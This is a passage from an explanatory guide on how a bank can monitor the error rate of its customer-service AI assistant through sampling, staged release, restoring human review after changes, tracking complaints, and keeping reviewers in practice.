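The time to an alarm depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of answers. If the assistant served only 5% of customers, the same 80 checks would still find the rise to 5% in under two days, but only about 35 customers would have received a wrong answer. This is the strongest argument for releasing to a small share of customers first.

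Seven hundred wrong billing answers are a nuisance, but the bank can mostly repair the damage. Once it knows the cause, it can search the log for the affected answers and send corrections. The same delay would be much worse for credit refusals. Suppose the bank checked ten of its 100 daily refusals and set an alarm to go off at two errors, and the error rate then rose from 3% to 15%. The alarm would take about 2.2 days, by which time the assistant would have wrongly refused about 33 customers. If each lost $1,000, the total loss would be $33,000, as much as the bank would save in 46 days by not reviewing the other 90 daily refusals. The bank can reopen a refusal, but by then the customer may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

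Sampling works worst for errors that are both rare and serious. The bank checks one billing answer in 100, so it has a 1% chance of catching any particular mistake. If the assistant told one customer a month to keep using a stolen card, the bank would find such an answer about once every eight years, and by then the customer would already have read it. Software or a person therefore needs to check for such errors before answers are released.

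### Events that should restore fuller review

A good record applies only to the assistant, customers and policy that produced it. When one of these changes, the bank should restore human review for the cases the change affects.

| Event | What the bank restores | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| New model or new instructions | Release to a small share of customers, with every case reviewed | The new version has earned each later stage |
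| New customer group, such as speakers of another language | Approval of every case from that group | The release rule has passed its test on that group |
| Changed fee or policy | Approval of every case the change affects | Reviewers have seen enough correct cases, including the exceptions |
| More complaints, or more successful appeals | A larger sample of the type of case concerned | The bank knows the cause |
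| One grave error | Approval of every case of that kind, immediately | The bank has fixed the cause and tested a block against it |

The bank may not know when the model has changed, because the company that hosts it may update it without notice. The bank should therefore run a fixed set of test questions every day and respond to an unexplained change in the results as it would to a new model.

The bank also has to make sure it can still carry out the review it plans to restore. If it has cut its billing review to 80 minutes a day, it can't suddenly find 22 reviewers. The quickest remedy for a fault in a new version is to return to the previous one. AWS recommends having software do this automatically when quality falls below a set level, and testing the procedure every three months. Returning to the old version doesn't help when the policy has changed, because the old version would apply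 the old policy. The bank can then restore review for the affected topic alone. If 300 customers a day ask about late fees, approving those answers takes one reviewer less than a day.

Utah controls one of these events by contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla and the state agencies to sign a written amendment before Nolla can change its treatment protocol.

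### Complaints as a signal

Complaints cost the bank nothing to collect and cover all 8,000 answers, not just 80. But customers complain only about mistakes they notice and dislike. People who write in a second language may get more wrong answers and may also be less likely to complain.

Suppose 5% of customers who get a wrong billing answer complain. At the normal error rate of 1%, the bank would receive four justified complaints a day. If the error rate rose to 5% with the same kinds of mistake, it would receive 20, and the increase would be easy to notice. But if all the new errors were in the customers' favour, the bank would still receive about four.

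A rise in complaints should therefore prompt the bank to look for a fault, but a low number should never justify less review. The bank should count complaints per 1,000 answers, because a busy month brings more complaints, and record how many were justified. An easier complaint form will also raise the number even if the assistant hasn't changed. Appeals also undercount errors. Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal against its refusals, so a small number of successful appeals would not have shown that few refusals were wrong.

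Organisations can make the signal stronger by telling people where to complain before anything goes wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to do this before its AI discusses a renewal, and allows users to complain directly to the state. Patients still won't complain about harm they haven't noticed, such as a medicine slowly damaging their kidneys while they feel well.

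### Keeping reviewers in practice

As the bank reviews fewer answers, its reviewers get less practice. If ten employees shared the daily sample of 80 billing answers, each would check eight. With 1% of answers wrong, each would see an error about once every 12 working days. They would also stop answering billing questions themselves, and could gradually forget the fee rules and their exceptions. The bank might not notice, because the assistant's error rate appears to fall when reviewers miss more errors.

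Giving the whole sample to two people would help, since each would then see an error every two or three days. The bank should also keep planting known errors and compare the share reviewers catch with the share they caught when people approved every case. If that share has fallen, the earlier alarm levels no longer indicate the same error rate, and the bank should retrain the reviewers before it relies on another month without an alarm.

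Reviewers could also answer some questions without the assistant's help. If ten employees each answered 20 real billing questions a week, at two minutes each, the work would cost about $267 a week. The assistant could answer the same questions unseen, as in the first stage, which would give the bank 200 comparisons a week. The bank would also have ten employees who could take over some of the work if it had to switch the assistant off.
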